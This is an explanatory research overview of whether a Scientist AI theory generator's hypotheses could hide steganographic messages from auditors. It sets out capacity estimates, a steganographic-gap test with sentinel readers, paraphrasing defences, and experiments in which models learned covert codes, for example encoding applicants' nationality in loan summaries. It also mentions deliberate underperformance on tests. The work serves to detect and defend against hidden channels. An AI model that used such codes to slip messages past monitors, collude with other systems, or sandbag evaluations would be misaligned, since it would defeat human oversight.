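# Who could decode hidden messages in an AI theory generator's hypotheses

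## The theory generator, its hypotheses and what a hidden message in them would be

A theory generator is a neural network that takes in observations and produces hypotheses that could explain them. It is one half of Scientist AI, a design for an AI system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach a goal. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has since founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build such a system.

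Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that onlookers do not notice the hidden message. It is relevant to theory generators because their hypotheses are texts, and a text's form can change without changing its meaning. If the form carried information, a hypothesis about a failed harvest could also contain a message unrelated to harvests. That message would matter only if someone or something could read it.

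### How the two networks divide the work

A hypothesis in this design is a piece of a causal model. It consists of a set of statements about the world and an account of which of the things they describe directly cause which others. Some statements concern things nobody has observed. For example, a hypothesis might include the statement "Salt has built up in the soil", with poor germination as the observed effect.

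Many hypotheses can fit the same data, and the generator's job is to sample among them rather than to pick a winner. The rate at which each hypothesis should come up follows Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

Here h is the hypothesis and D is the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of getting D if h were true. The prior, P(h), is higher for shorter hypotheses. It halves with every extra bit needed to write h in the chosen language, so a long theory has to fit the data much better than a short one to compete with it.

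Suppose hypothesis A is that crop yields are falling because of salt in the soil, and hypothesis B is that they are falling because of salt and a new pest. B takes three more bits to write, so the prior favours A by 8 to 1. If the observed yields are four times as probable under B, the combined odds favour A by 8 to 4. If these were the only two hypotheses, a perfectly trained generator would output A in two thirds of its draws and B in one third.

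The second network, the inference network, answers questions with probabilities. In principle it averages over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability, the P(h | D) above:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(h | D) × P(Y | X, h)

X is the question with its context, and Y is a possible answer. If A implies a 90% chance that yields fall again next year and B implies 30%, the right output is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3, or 70%. Bengio and colleagues want this averaging for safety, because ordinary training can make a network fully confident in one explanation when several fit equally well. If only one of the others predicts that an action will do harm, the network's output won't reflect that risk.

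Nobody can list every possible theory, so both networks only approximate these formulas. For the generator, the 2025 proposal suggests generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects at rates proportional to a given score. Here the score is prior times likelihood, and the network can learn from the scores of individual hypotheses without a list of all the others. The generator's samples then become training examples for the inference network. The inference network may also supply estimates of the likelihoods, which affect the hypotheses the generator tends to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, researchers had tried such methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network far smaller than a frontier model to write.

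### Why the hypotheses are in plain language

Bengio and colleagues consider people's ability to understand why the system gives its answers a core safety requirement. The inference network will often fail to meet it, because its quick answers would resemble a physicist's intuition about how water will move, which is often right but hard to put into words. The hypotheses therefore have to provide the explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for brevity to produce compact hypotheses in which each effect has few direct causes, much like the theories of human science. They also want users to be able to ask for a deeper justification of any part.

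The later work also relies on readability to detect agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that if the system's account of the data involves an agent with aims, and the system can put that account into words, the agent should appear in the sampled explanations, where an auditor could find it. This argument assumes that the auditor can learn everything from the text that any other reader can. Steganography can break this assumption. For example, an auditor might approve a paragraph about soil salinity from which another reader extracts a hidden message.

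In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might prove hard. He answered that the meaning of the latent variables, the unobserved causes that the hypotheses name, might drift into something else. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out completely, and he suggested evaluations that compare the meanings with those an ordinary language model would give. Steganography is a different failure because the words keep their meaning. In a steganographic text, "drought" still means drought, but the choice of that word over "dry spell" carries extra information. An evaluation that checks only what the words mean could therefore catch drift and still miss steganography.

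### The design in 2026

The split between generator and inference network remains, but its form has changed. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, shows an intermediate stage in which a neural network generates latent variables named in natural language and causal mechanisms written in computer code. By 2026 the two components have become the Explainer and the Predictor. Given a question, the Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that might help to answer it, sometimes with a structure such as a chain of argument. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and of the answer given the statements. The system can repeat this with several sets and average the results, or the Predictor can answer directly, without any latent statements. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), from October 2026, describes the same division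 of labour.

The source of the probabilities changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions. In the 2025 version, the generator samples whole theories or pieces of them, and how often it samples a theory expresses how much weight that theory deserves. In the 2026 version, the Explainer only chooses what to consider. Bengio and colleagues call it "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The Explainer is still a trained network that writes text for another network to evaluate, so the terms theory generator and inference network fit both versions.

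The change leaves less room for hidden messages, because the outputs are smaller and the rules settle part of their content. When a question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. But the change also creates an opportunity for hidden messages, because the Predictor now evaluates each proposed statement and learns from it during training, and the system can show the same statements to a user as a trace of its reasoning. The same text then reaches both a network and a person, and only the person reads it as an auditor would.

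### Two prisoners, a warden and a hypothesis about crops

The standard picture of steganography comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who presented it in 1983 in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read every one. They must write letters that look harmless to him but tell each other something about the escape, which they can do because they agreed on secret information before their arrest. In Simmons's original version, the warden also hopes to slip in forged letters, so the prisoners insist on a way to authenticate what they receive, and the hidden channel runs through the authentication. Later writers on steganography mostly leave out the forgery and authentication.

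In the story, one prisoner is the sender, the other is the receiver, the letter is the innocent text, and the secret agreement is the shared key. With a theory generator, the generator is the sender, a hypothesis is the letter, and the warden is the human auditor or monitoring program that approves the hypotheses. It is an open question who the receiver is and what the key is, since two networks have no chance to agree on one beforehand as the prisoners did. Unlike the prisoners, who intend to deceive, a network could end up with a link between the form of its text and some other information simply because training produced it, without any intent.

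Take a hypothesis that a generator might plausibly write:

> Yield in the district fell because of drought, soil salinity, fungal disease, late planting, a shortage of fertiliser and the loss of pollinators.

Suppose that the six causes act side by side, so that their order means nothing. Suppose also that five of the terms have an equivalent: "yield" or "output per hectare", "drought" or "prolonged dry spell", "soil salinity" or "salt in the soil", "late planting" or "delayed sowing", "pollinators" or "pollinating insects". Then this sentence makes the same claim:

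> Output per hectare in the district fell because of the loss of pollinating insects, delayed sowing, fungal disease, salt in the soil, a shortage of fertiliser and a prolonged dry spell.

An agronomist would test both sentences in the same way. The six causes can be listed in 6! = 720 orders, and five terms with two wordings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the hypothesis has 720 × 32 = 23,040 forms with the same meaning. Choosing one of these forms can encode about 14.5 bits of information, slightly more than three letters of the alphabet. A hundred such hypotheses could carry about 1,450 bits, or 180 bytes, which is roughly a short text message.

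That figure is an upper limit on how much the form could carry, and it isn't evidence that the form carries anything. Many of the 23,040 forms would also look odd to an agronomist, who expects the main cause near the front, so they would be poor places to hide a message.

Such variation can arise beyond this example. Bengio and colleagues note that many different programs can implement the same causal model, and that whether two programs are equivalent can be subtle enough that the system has to learn it. They also describe two models that no observation can tell apart, one deriving an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms and the other doing the reverse.

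An assessor can use the sampling rule to work out how often equivalent forms of a hypothesis should appear relative to one another. All 23,040 versions make the same predictions, so they have the same likelihood. If they are also equally long, they have the same prior, and a perfectly trained generator would produce each equally often, regardless of other circumstances. A version three bits longer than an equivalent one should appear one eighth as often. If a generator matched its target distribution exactly and made independent random draws, its choice of form would therefore carry no hidden message.

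Real generators will miss the target, but a miss does not by itself show a hidden message. A network that learned from human writing may put drought first in most of its lists because people do. The overall frequencies can also look right when the choices do carry a message, if the message itself looks like random noise, as encrypted text does. Counting forms can therefore raise or lower suspicion, but to settle the matter an assessor has to look at what a reader can get out of the text.

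### Who might read it

Four kinds of reader come into question, and each would need something different:

- The inference network could learn to decode because it trains on what the generator writes, so training can pick up any regularity in the form that improves its predictions.
- Later instances of the generator, whether copies or retrained successors, could decode because they share its weights or learned from its outputs, even though the design forbids memory between queries.
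- Other AI agents could decode if they hold a shared key, or if both systems would settle on the same code without one because it stands out to each of them.
- Human readers could decode if someone gives them the key, or if the pattern is regular enough for them to find by close study and statistics.

A person can be the warden in one setting and the receiver in another. For example, an auditor who knows nothing about a code is the warden, while an engineer who built the code into the training data is a receiver.

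Discussions of hidden messages tend to conflate three questions that have different answers: whether the generator could encode a message, whether training would lead it to do so, and whether anyone could read the result. The crop example suggests that almost any hypothesis of moderate length has room for a small message. On training, the designers argue that the prior should penalise theories with hidden agendas because they take more bits to write, but listing the same six causes in a different order takes no more bits.

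An assessor can make considerable progress on whether anyone could read a hidden message without settling the other two questions. If no reader can recover the content, it cannot inform anyone's decision, however it got there. A finding that no reader can recover it should be dated, because a more capable reader may later examine archived hypotheses. The inference network is harder to assess this way because it trains together with the generator, so whether training would produce a code and whether this network could read it are nearly the same question.

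### What evidence exists

No published experiment appears to have tested a theory generator of this kind for hidden messages. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue from definitions, requirements and a theorem, and they specify some parts of the system, such as the conversion of raw text into training statements, only by what those parts must achieve. They also leave open whether their safety properties hold when several Predictors interact, one of the settings where a receiver might appear.

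In the closest experiment on the design's own terms, Potash tested whether seven current language models give probabilities that fit together, meaning that a model's direct answer to a question matches the answer assembled from its separate judgments about the hidden causes. None of the seven was a Scientist AI, and the study did not look for codes. Part of the test put each question in three wordings that differed only in the opening phrase. One asked for a probability, for example, and another asked how likely the event was. The mismatch between direct and assembled answers shifted from wording to wording, with a standard deviation of 0.16 log-odds for the steadiest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and 0.64 for the least steady, Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a probability of 50%, that is about 4 and 15 percentage points. Some of the shift may be ordinary variation that would also appear if the identical question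 were asked twice. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a network reading a hypothesis responds only to its meaning. Decoding a hidden message would require sensitivity to form, but also much more than that.

Most of the evidence about particular readers therefore has to come from ordinary language models, and how well it applies to the theory generator depends on which version of the design someone builds. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a short-term version that adapts an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. Such a generator would share its pre-training, and presumably many of its habits of wording, with the models in the experiments. In the full design, the Predictor of the 2026 paper starts from scratch rather than from a pre-trained language model. Codes that depend on two systems having learned from the same human text in the same way might then be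 less likely to arise, though nobody has measured this.

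## Measuring whether a reader gets more from a hypothesis than it says

An assessor can begin by calculating how many bits the form of a hypothesis can carry. If it can carry only a few, no reader, however capable, can get a long message out of a handful of hypotheses. If it can carry enough for a message, the assessor can check what a reader would need to have in common with the generator to decode it, and then test whether the reader gains more from the text than its plain meaning explains.

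### How much the form can carry

The form of the crop-yield hypothesis can carry about 14.5 bits, with 9.5 from the order of the causes (log₂ 720) and 5 from the five word choices. An 800-bit message, enough for 100 characters of plain text, would therefore need 56 such hypotheses (800 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 55.2).

Rules about form reduce how much hidden information a hypothesis can carry. If the system always lists the causes alphabetically, their order carries no information, so 5 bits per hypothesis remain and the same message needs 160 hypotheses. If a glossary instead allows only one term for each thing, the 9.5 bits from ordering remain and the message needs 85 hypotheses.

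These figures assume that every form is equally likely. A generator might instead write "drought" nine times out of ten and "prolonged dry spell" only once. A code that left those proportions unchanged could put about 0.47 bits into the choice instead of 1. If all five terms were as uneven and the causes were listed in alphabetical order, an 800-bit message would need 342 hypotheses. A code that changed the proportions could carry more, but the assessor might find it by counting the forms.

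Limited capacity is a weak defence against short messages. Under either rule, a single hypothesis has room for one bit, which is enough to signal whether a claim is true or whether somebody is testing the system. The calculation also covers only the form of a hypothesis, and a generator that can choose which causes to name can encode more in the content.

### What sender and receiver must share

Room for a message is no use to a reader who lacks the code. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, listed what two parties must have in common before one can read what the other has hidden. Their list covers three classes of steganography:

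- Covertext modification changes an existing innocent text, for example by swapping words.
- Complexity-theoretic steganography hides a message from any observer with realistic computing power.
- Information-theoretic steganography gives the texts the same statistical distribution as innocent ones, so that even unlimited computing power does not help the observer.

| What both must share | Covertext modification | Complexity-theoretic | Information-theoretic |
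|---|---|---|---|
| The set of symbols that the code uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rule for turning a message into text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rule for turning the text back into the message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public keys, or a shared generator of pseudo-random numbers | No | Yes | No |
| A one-time pad, a secret random string for a single use | No | No | Yes |

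A code in the wording of the crop hypothesis would be covertext modification, the least demanding class. The most secure class is the most demanding because it uses a one-time pad, which has to be as long as the message. An 800-bit message therefore requires 800 random bits that both parties have and the auditor does not.

For each reader, the assessor can go down the relevant column and ask whether the reader could have got each item from training, from inherited weights, from someone else or by settling on it independently. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents can often coordinate on approximately shared knowledge, so an imperfect match may be enough. A missing item therefore makes decoding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

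The reader also needs the skill to use what it shares with the generator. In the same 2024 study, GPT-4 could perform symmetric-key encryption, in which one secret key both encrypts and decrypts a message, only when it had a tool for running code. The result is too old to show that current models have the same limit, but the tool's effect is a good reason to record which tools each reader has.

### Information that depends on the reader

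Shannon's information theory measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text. By that measure, a letter in a breakable cipher contains as much information about an escape plan as the same letter in plain text, even if the warden can't decipher it. An assessor who wants to know how much a particular reader can learn needs a different measure.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one. Let Z be the text, Y the answer to some question, and V the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y is the average penalty that its best method incurs:

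H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | z)

Here f(y | z) is the probability that method f gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The penalty is zero for full confidence in the right answer and grows as that confidence falls. Usable information is the amount by which the text reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Suppose the generator's data include the location of a farming district, but its hypothesis about crop yields does not mention it. Let Y be whether the district is in the north or the south, with both equally likely. Without the text, a reader can only guess, so its uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. If the text lets the reader choose correctly 80% of the time, and the reader always assigns its choice a probability of 80%, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The text then contains 0.28 bits of usable information about Y for that reader.

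The definition requires V to include methods that ignore the text. A reader can therefore always fall back on what it knew before, so usable information, averaged over many texts, cannot be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single texts, which is negative when the reader would have done better without the text. An assessor could use this version to find the hypotheses in an archive that most help a suspected receiver.

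Usable information, unlike Shannon information, can grow through computation. Decrypting a letter adds no Shannon information, but it lets someone use contents they could not use before. A finding that a reader gets nothing from a hypothesis therefore applies only to that reader, with the tools and time it had.

### The steganographic gap

A reader can gain usable information from a hypothesis that contains no hidden message, because readers also learn from its plain meaning. If the south is drier, a reader who sees drought given as the cause can infer without any code that the district is somewhat more likely to be southern. To separate hidden information from plain meaning, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted reader of comparable ability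 that does not know the code.

They also replace the logarithmic penalty with any score that matters to the assessor, such as the percentage of correct answers. Write U(Y | X) for the best average score that a reader can reach from the question and its context, X, and U(Y | X, Z) for its best score when it also has the text. The reader's gain from the text is

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

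Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which has no units and a maximum of 1 when neither gain is negative:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

In the north-or-south example, suppose the hypothesis raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 56%. The gains are 30 and 6 points, so the gap is 24 points and the normalised gap is 24/30, or 0.8. This means that four fifths of the receiver's gain from the text was unavailable to the sentinel. The sentinel's 6-point gain is roughly what an ordinary reader could infer from the causes the hypothesis names.

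The normalised gap depends on the score used. If both readers state probabilities that match their success rates, the receiver scores 0.28 bits on the logarithmic measure and the sentinel scores 0.01, so the normalised gap is 0.96. An assessor should therefore choose the score before running the test and report the four underlying results along with the gap.

The sample also has to be large enough. If each of the four percentages comes from 400 independent questions, the 24-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. With 50 questions each, the standard error is about 13 points, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

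Comparing readers in this way doesn't require a known distribution of innocent texts, which older methods need in order to look for deviations. Nobody has such a distribution for the reasoning of language models, and the best codes leave no deviation to find. But the assessor must be able to capture the text and show it to both readers, observe their responses without causing harm, and see the effect of any message before the test ends. Stored hypotheses can be captured and replayed, and an inference network that only outputs probabilities is easy to observe safely. The time limit is harder to satisfy, because a reader might act on a message long after the test.

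### How the measure behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes that they had built in, because they judged that current language models had only nascent steganographic abilities. In their main experiments, one model was both sender and receiver, writing out its reasoning on a problem and later using that reasoning to answer. This setup is more like a later copy of a generator reading an earlier hypothesis than like two unrelated models communicating.

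In the simplest experiment, the researchers created the difference between the readers themselves. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, other exam questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The receiver saw the original, while the sentinel saw a copy with some of the words in a simple letter cipher. With an identical model as sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. This confirms that the arithmetic behaves sensibly, but it doesn't test whether the method can find an unknown code.

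A harder experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to teach models private codewords for heads and tails. One model learned no codewords, another learned one for each side of the coin, and a third could use two for each side. The gap was about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. With the four-codeword model as receiver, the gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had no codewords and 0.29 when it had two. With the two-codeword model as receiver and the model without codewords as sentinel, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two of the receiver's codewords in both the 0.29 and 0.70 comparisons, so counting the codewords a sentinel lacks is a poor substitute for measuring what it can decode.

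In a third experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 samples of reasoning in cipher. The model had to write a program containing a backdoor, a concealed function that a secret input switches on, and the test question was what that input was. For every sentinel tried, the gap grew with the amount of training. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's ciphers, or that stricter safeguards limited GPT-5's performance.

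The most instructive result for a theory generator was a gap of zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality determined the decision in the training data, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to write negatively about one group and positively about the other. Its decisions were about 90% accurate, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses. But an untrained copy of the model read the summaries just as well, with both reaching 88% in the test, because any capable model could pick up the tone.

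So the gap measures one reader's advantage over another, not everything that a text conveys beyond its literal statements. If every language model could decode a pattern in the generator's hypotheses and no person could, a test with a language model as sentinel would show no gap. Anwar and colleagues propose using human readers as the sentinel when the aim is for people to understand the reasoning, as it is in the Scientist AI design. They add that an earlier study of the loan task found a private code after much longer training, so a gap of zero early in training may not last.

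### Choosing a sentinel for each reader

A good sentinel matches the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code. The pairings below apply this criterion to the four readers, but nobody has tried them on a theory generator yet.

| Reader | Suitable sentinel | What could distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The inference network | A second network of the same design, trained on the same questions and data but on hypotheses with reshuffled order and wording | Reshuffling may damage the meaning and leave the sentinel less well trained |
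| Later instances of the generator | A generator of the same size and design, trained from a different random start and never on the suspect generator's outputs | Similar training data may give both the same habits and hide a code they share |
| Other AI agents | The same underlying model without the suspected key, message history or tools, and an equally capable model from another family | The related model may work out the code unaided |
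| Human readers | A person with the same expertise and the same time who has never had the key | A difference in expertise may look like a code |

A weaker sentinel can produce a gap where no code exists. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a minimal case in which the text is a noisy measurement of the answer and contains no hidden message. A receiver that can set a sensible threshold is right 69% of the time, 19 points above the 50% scored by a sentinel that can only give the same answer every time. The same could happen if the assessor compared an agronomist with a layperson on the crop hypothesis.

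A weak sentinel can also push the result the other way. In the letter-cipher experiment, a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters benefited more from lightly encoded reasoning than the larger model did, because it started from a lower score, so the gap was negative. With the loan summaries, both models ended at 88%, but the sentinel had started lower and gained about twice as much. A sentinel with a poor starting score could therefore mask a real code, which is another reason to look at the four scores as well as the gap.

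A sentinel of the right ability may still do badly if the text is in an unfamiliar style. In another experiment on loan summaries, a sentinel trained on short bulleted summaries was 68% accurate on that kind of text but only 48% accurate on long, analytical summaries that contained a code. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so style accounted for about 17 points of the 52-point gap.

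A control makes these errors easier to spot. Before the main test, the assessor can give both readers hypotheses that cannot contain the suspected code, such as ones whose order and wording a program has randomized. If the receiver still gains more, the two readers differ in ability or training, and the assessor needs a better-matched pair. The assessor can also test several sentinels of increasing ability, because a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code than one that appears only with a weak sentinel.

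More thinking time can improve a sentinel too. When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels reason for longer about the coin-tracking texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often stated what the codewords stood for. An assessor should give the sentinel plenty of time to reason before concluding that only the receiver can read the text.

### Asking about the wrong thing

The test can only find messages that help answer the assessor's question. If the form of the crop hypotheses encoded the name of the seed supplier, a question about north and south would show no gap unless the supplier's name gave a clue to the location.

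The gap can differ greatly between two questions about the same text. Anwar and colleagues inserted remarks into some samples of mathematical reasoning, such as a statement that the model was being evaluated. They then put words in the samples into cipher but left the numbers alone. When the task was to give the answer to the problem, the gap stayed near zero, since the numbers were enough. When the task was to tell whether a sample contained one of the remarks, the gap rose sharply as more of the words were put into cipher.

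The same paper proves that no finite list of questions can detect every hidden message. For any such list, some hidden message produces no gap on the listed questions but a positive gap on a question outside the list. This limit does not make the method useless.

Such a message has to be useless for every question on the list, so each added question rules out more messages. An assessor can therefore choose questions based on the harms that matter, such as whether a reader can learn from the text that a test is under way, which answer earns a reward, or what another system plans to do.

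Missing context can also hide a message. Suppose the receiver could learn from a hypothesis only whether the right answer matches a coin toss, and the test did not reveal the toss. The hypothesis would not help the receiver during the test, but the receiver would know the answer once it learned how the coin landed. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any test context. The practical remedy is to give readers the same kinds of background information in the test that they will have when they use the hypotheses.

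The results also depend on how well the assessor draws out each reader's ability. Poor instructions to the sentinel inflate the gap, while poor instructions to the receiver shrink it. A receiver that recognises the test might also underperform on purpose. This applies mainly to other AI agents and people, because the inference network has no goals if the design works as intended. Anwar and colleagues argue that underperforming on purpose is harder here than in most tests, because the receiver would have to match the score of a sentinel whose identity it may not know.

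### Paraphrasing as a test, and its limit

Rewriting a hypothesis in other words should destroy any code in the wording but keep the meaning. If the receiver's advantage disappears after the rewrite, it probably came from the wording. For the crop hypothesis, a program could shuffle the six causes and choose the five terms again at random, without a language model. Less structured text needs a paraphraser that understands it, and that paraphraser will make mistakes.

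Anwar and colleagues measured how well this works on six simple codes, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the content. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write loan summaries that encoded the applicant's nationality, and to decide on applications from those summaries. A reader that could not decode the nationality would reach about 70% accuracy. The researchers then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code, once with instructions to preserve every detail and once with instructions to disrupt any possible code.

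| Where the code was | Accuracy on the original | After light paraphrase | After heavy paraphrase | Gap on the original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Formatting: style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| Wording: choice between two synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Wording: active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Content: which risks the summary raised | 100% | 100% | 95% | 48 |
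| Content: favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28 |

Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six codes. Heavy paraphrasing disrupted all four codes in formatting and wording but left both codes in the content almost intact. It also damaged the meaning in 16% of the summaries checked, in one case changing annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the figure. The researchers planted all six codes by training on examples, and codes that arise without such training may be less regular and easier to break.

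These errors matter for a method that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning in its models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The method involves training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then comparing their performance. As Anwar and colleagues point out, equal performance could mean that there was no code or that the code survived the paraphrase. Worse performance after paraphrasing could mean that the paraphrase removed the code or damaged the meaning. The sentinel suggested above for the inference network relies on the same kind of comparison, so the assessor should first confirm that the reshuffled hypotheses still support correct answers to ordinary questions.

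A paraphraser can also make a code readable to the auditor instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the gap on the coin-tracking texts and penalized it whenever the receiver's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the content clear to the sentinel, while the receiver gained as much as before.

The survival of codes in the content is not just a failing of current paraphrasers. Motwani and colleagues prove a limit that holds even for an ideal one. Suppose the generator first chooses a meaning, M, and then a wording, Z. An ideal paraphraser keeps M and draws a fresh wording, Z′. The new text depends on the old one only through the meaning, so the information that passes between them cannot exceed the uncertainty about the meaning:

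I(Z; Z′) ≤ H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

H(M) is the semantic entropy, and p(m) is the probability that the generator chooses meaning m. If the generator always gave the same explanation for the same data, H(M) would be zero and no message could survive. In the earlier example, the generator names salt alone as the cause in two thirds of its draws and salt with a new pest in one third, so H(M) is 0.92 bits. Encoding an 800-bit message in those choices would take at least 872 hypotheses. With 64 equally plausible theories, the bound rises to 6 bits per hypothesis, more than the five word choices could carry.

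Motwani and colleagues do not expect any real code to reach the bound, partly because the same words can express different meanings. But a theory generator is designed to have semantic entropy, and reducing the variety of its explanations to close a hidden channel would undermine its purpose.

Paraphrasing is therefore most useful in combination with the gap. In the loan experiment, heavy paraphrasing changed the gap only slightly, from 48 to 42 points for one content code and from 28 to 30 for the other. If a gap in the crop example survived a careful rewrite, the assessor would next have to find out whether the receiver was simply the better agronomist or whether the generator was passing it hidden information through its choice of causes.

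## Checking the inference network trained alongside the generator

Training two networks together can build a code between them in small steps, without the agreement that Simmons's prisoners had to make before their arrest. Suppose the generator happens to write "drought" a little more often for northern districts and "prolonged dry spell" a little more often for southern ones. A network that has to predict the location from those hypotheses makes fewer errors if it responds to the difference, so training strengthens that response. If the generator's score depends on how well the other network predicts, wording that fits the pattern now scores higher, and training makes it more common.

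### How each network trains the other

The 2025 Scientist AI design has both halves of this loop, since the generator's samples train the inference network, which may in turn estimate the likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues expect to need such estimates because a hypothesis and the data each cover only some aspects of the world. An exact likelihood would require summing over everything that both leave unstated. Any error in the estimate changes how often the generator learns to write that hypothesis.

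Take two equally long versions of the crop hypothesis that differ in one term, with "drought" in version A and "prolonged dry spell" in version B. Their priors and true likelihoods are equal. But suppose the inference network puts the probability of the data at 2⁻²⁰ under A and 2⁻²³ under B, a difference of 3 bits. The ratio of the two targets is then

2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻²³ = 2³ = 8

and training pushes the generator to write A eight times as often as B. Three bits is a large error. The wording shifts that Potash measured in current language models would, for improbable data, correspond to about a quarter of a bit in the steadiest model and just under one bit in the least steady. A one-bit difference would make A twice as common as B.

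A wording preference can carry a message only if it depends on the data. For example, the inference network might favour "drought" by 3 bits for northern districts and "prolonged dry spell" by 3 bits for southern ones. A reader could then guess the region correctly from that one word choice 89% of the time, gaining about half a bit of information. If all five word choices in the crop hypothesis had independent preferences of this size, a reader who went with the majority would be right 98.8% of the time.

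The loop may do nothing to correct such a lean once it exists. Suppose half the districts are northern, and the generator writes "drought" for a share p of the northern districts and a share 1 − p of the southern ones, and "prolonged dry spell" for the rest. A well-trained inference network trained on these examples will put the probability of a northern location at p given "drought" and at 1 − p given "prolonged dry spell". For a northern district, the two wordings therefore score in the ratio p to 1 − p, the same ratio in which the generator already writes them. Every value of p therefore reproduces itself, including one half, where there is no code, and eight ninths, where there is a fairly good one.

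This calculation assumes that the location is part of the data to be explained and that the inference network learns from hypotheses paired with the real data that prompted them. The developers could instead run each hypothesis forward to simulate data. If the simulation used only the hypothesis's meaning, wording and location would be unrelated in the training examples, and the lean would disappear as the network learned. Bengio and colleagues say the network could in principle learn from simulations alone, but that developers could add real data. An assessor should therefore first find out how the developers made the training pairs.

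The loop could also amplify a slight preference. If the generator favoured high scores more than proportionally, for example by squaring the odds in each round of training, a ratio of 52 to 48 would grow to about 13 to 1 in five rounds. Bengio and colleagues mention such adjustments as a way to turn a proportional sampler into an optimizer, so the assessor should ask whether the developers have used one.

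### A code between two image networks

The classic demonstration that joint training can produce a code comes from images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method that translates one kind of image into another without matched pairs to learn from. They gave it about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps and trained it for 500 passes through the data. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushed F to make maps that look like maps. The remaining part of the loss was the cyclic consistency loss:

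‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars denote the difference between two images. The loss is low when F turns a photograph into a map and G turns that map back into the original photograph.

The reconstructions were nearly identical to the original photographs, even for photographs that the networks had not seen in training. This should be impossible from a map alone, because photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can share the same map. In one case, the reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

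To find out where the dots had gone, Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the generated maps. A faint, fine-grained signal appeared in areas that had looked empty, and a comparison confirmed that a real map lacked it. They then added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256, too weak for a person to notice, did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the map's faint, fine detail rather than in the streets and buildings that a person sees.

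The code had some structure. The researchers edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. But when they added one of the changes to the map of a different scene, G did not always produce a tree.

G had also adapted to the code during training. Starting from almost any map, Chu and colleagues could find a visually indistinguishable one from which G would produce a photograph of their choice. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, so G was learning to respond to fainter signals. They describe this as cooperation between the two networks. For an assessor, this means that the code depends partly on the reader, and a different reader of equal ability might get nothing from the same map.

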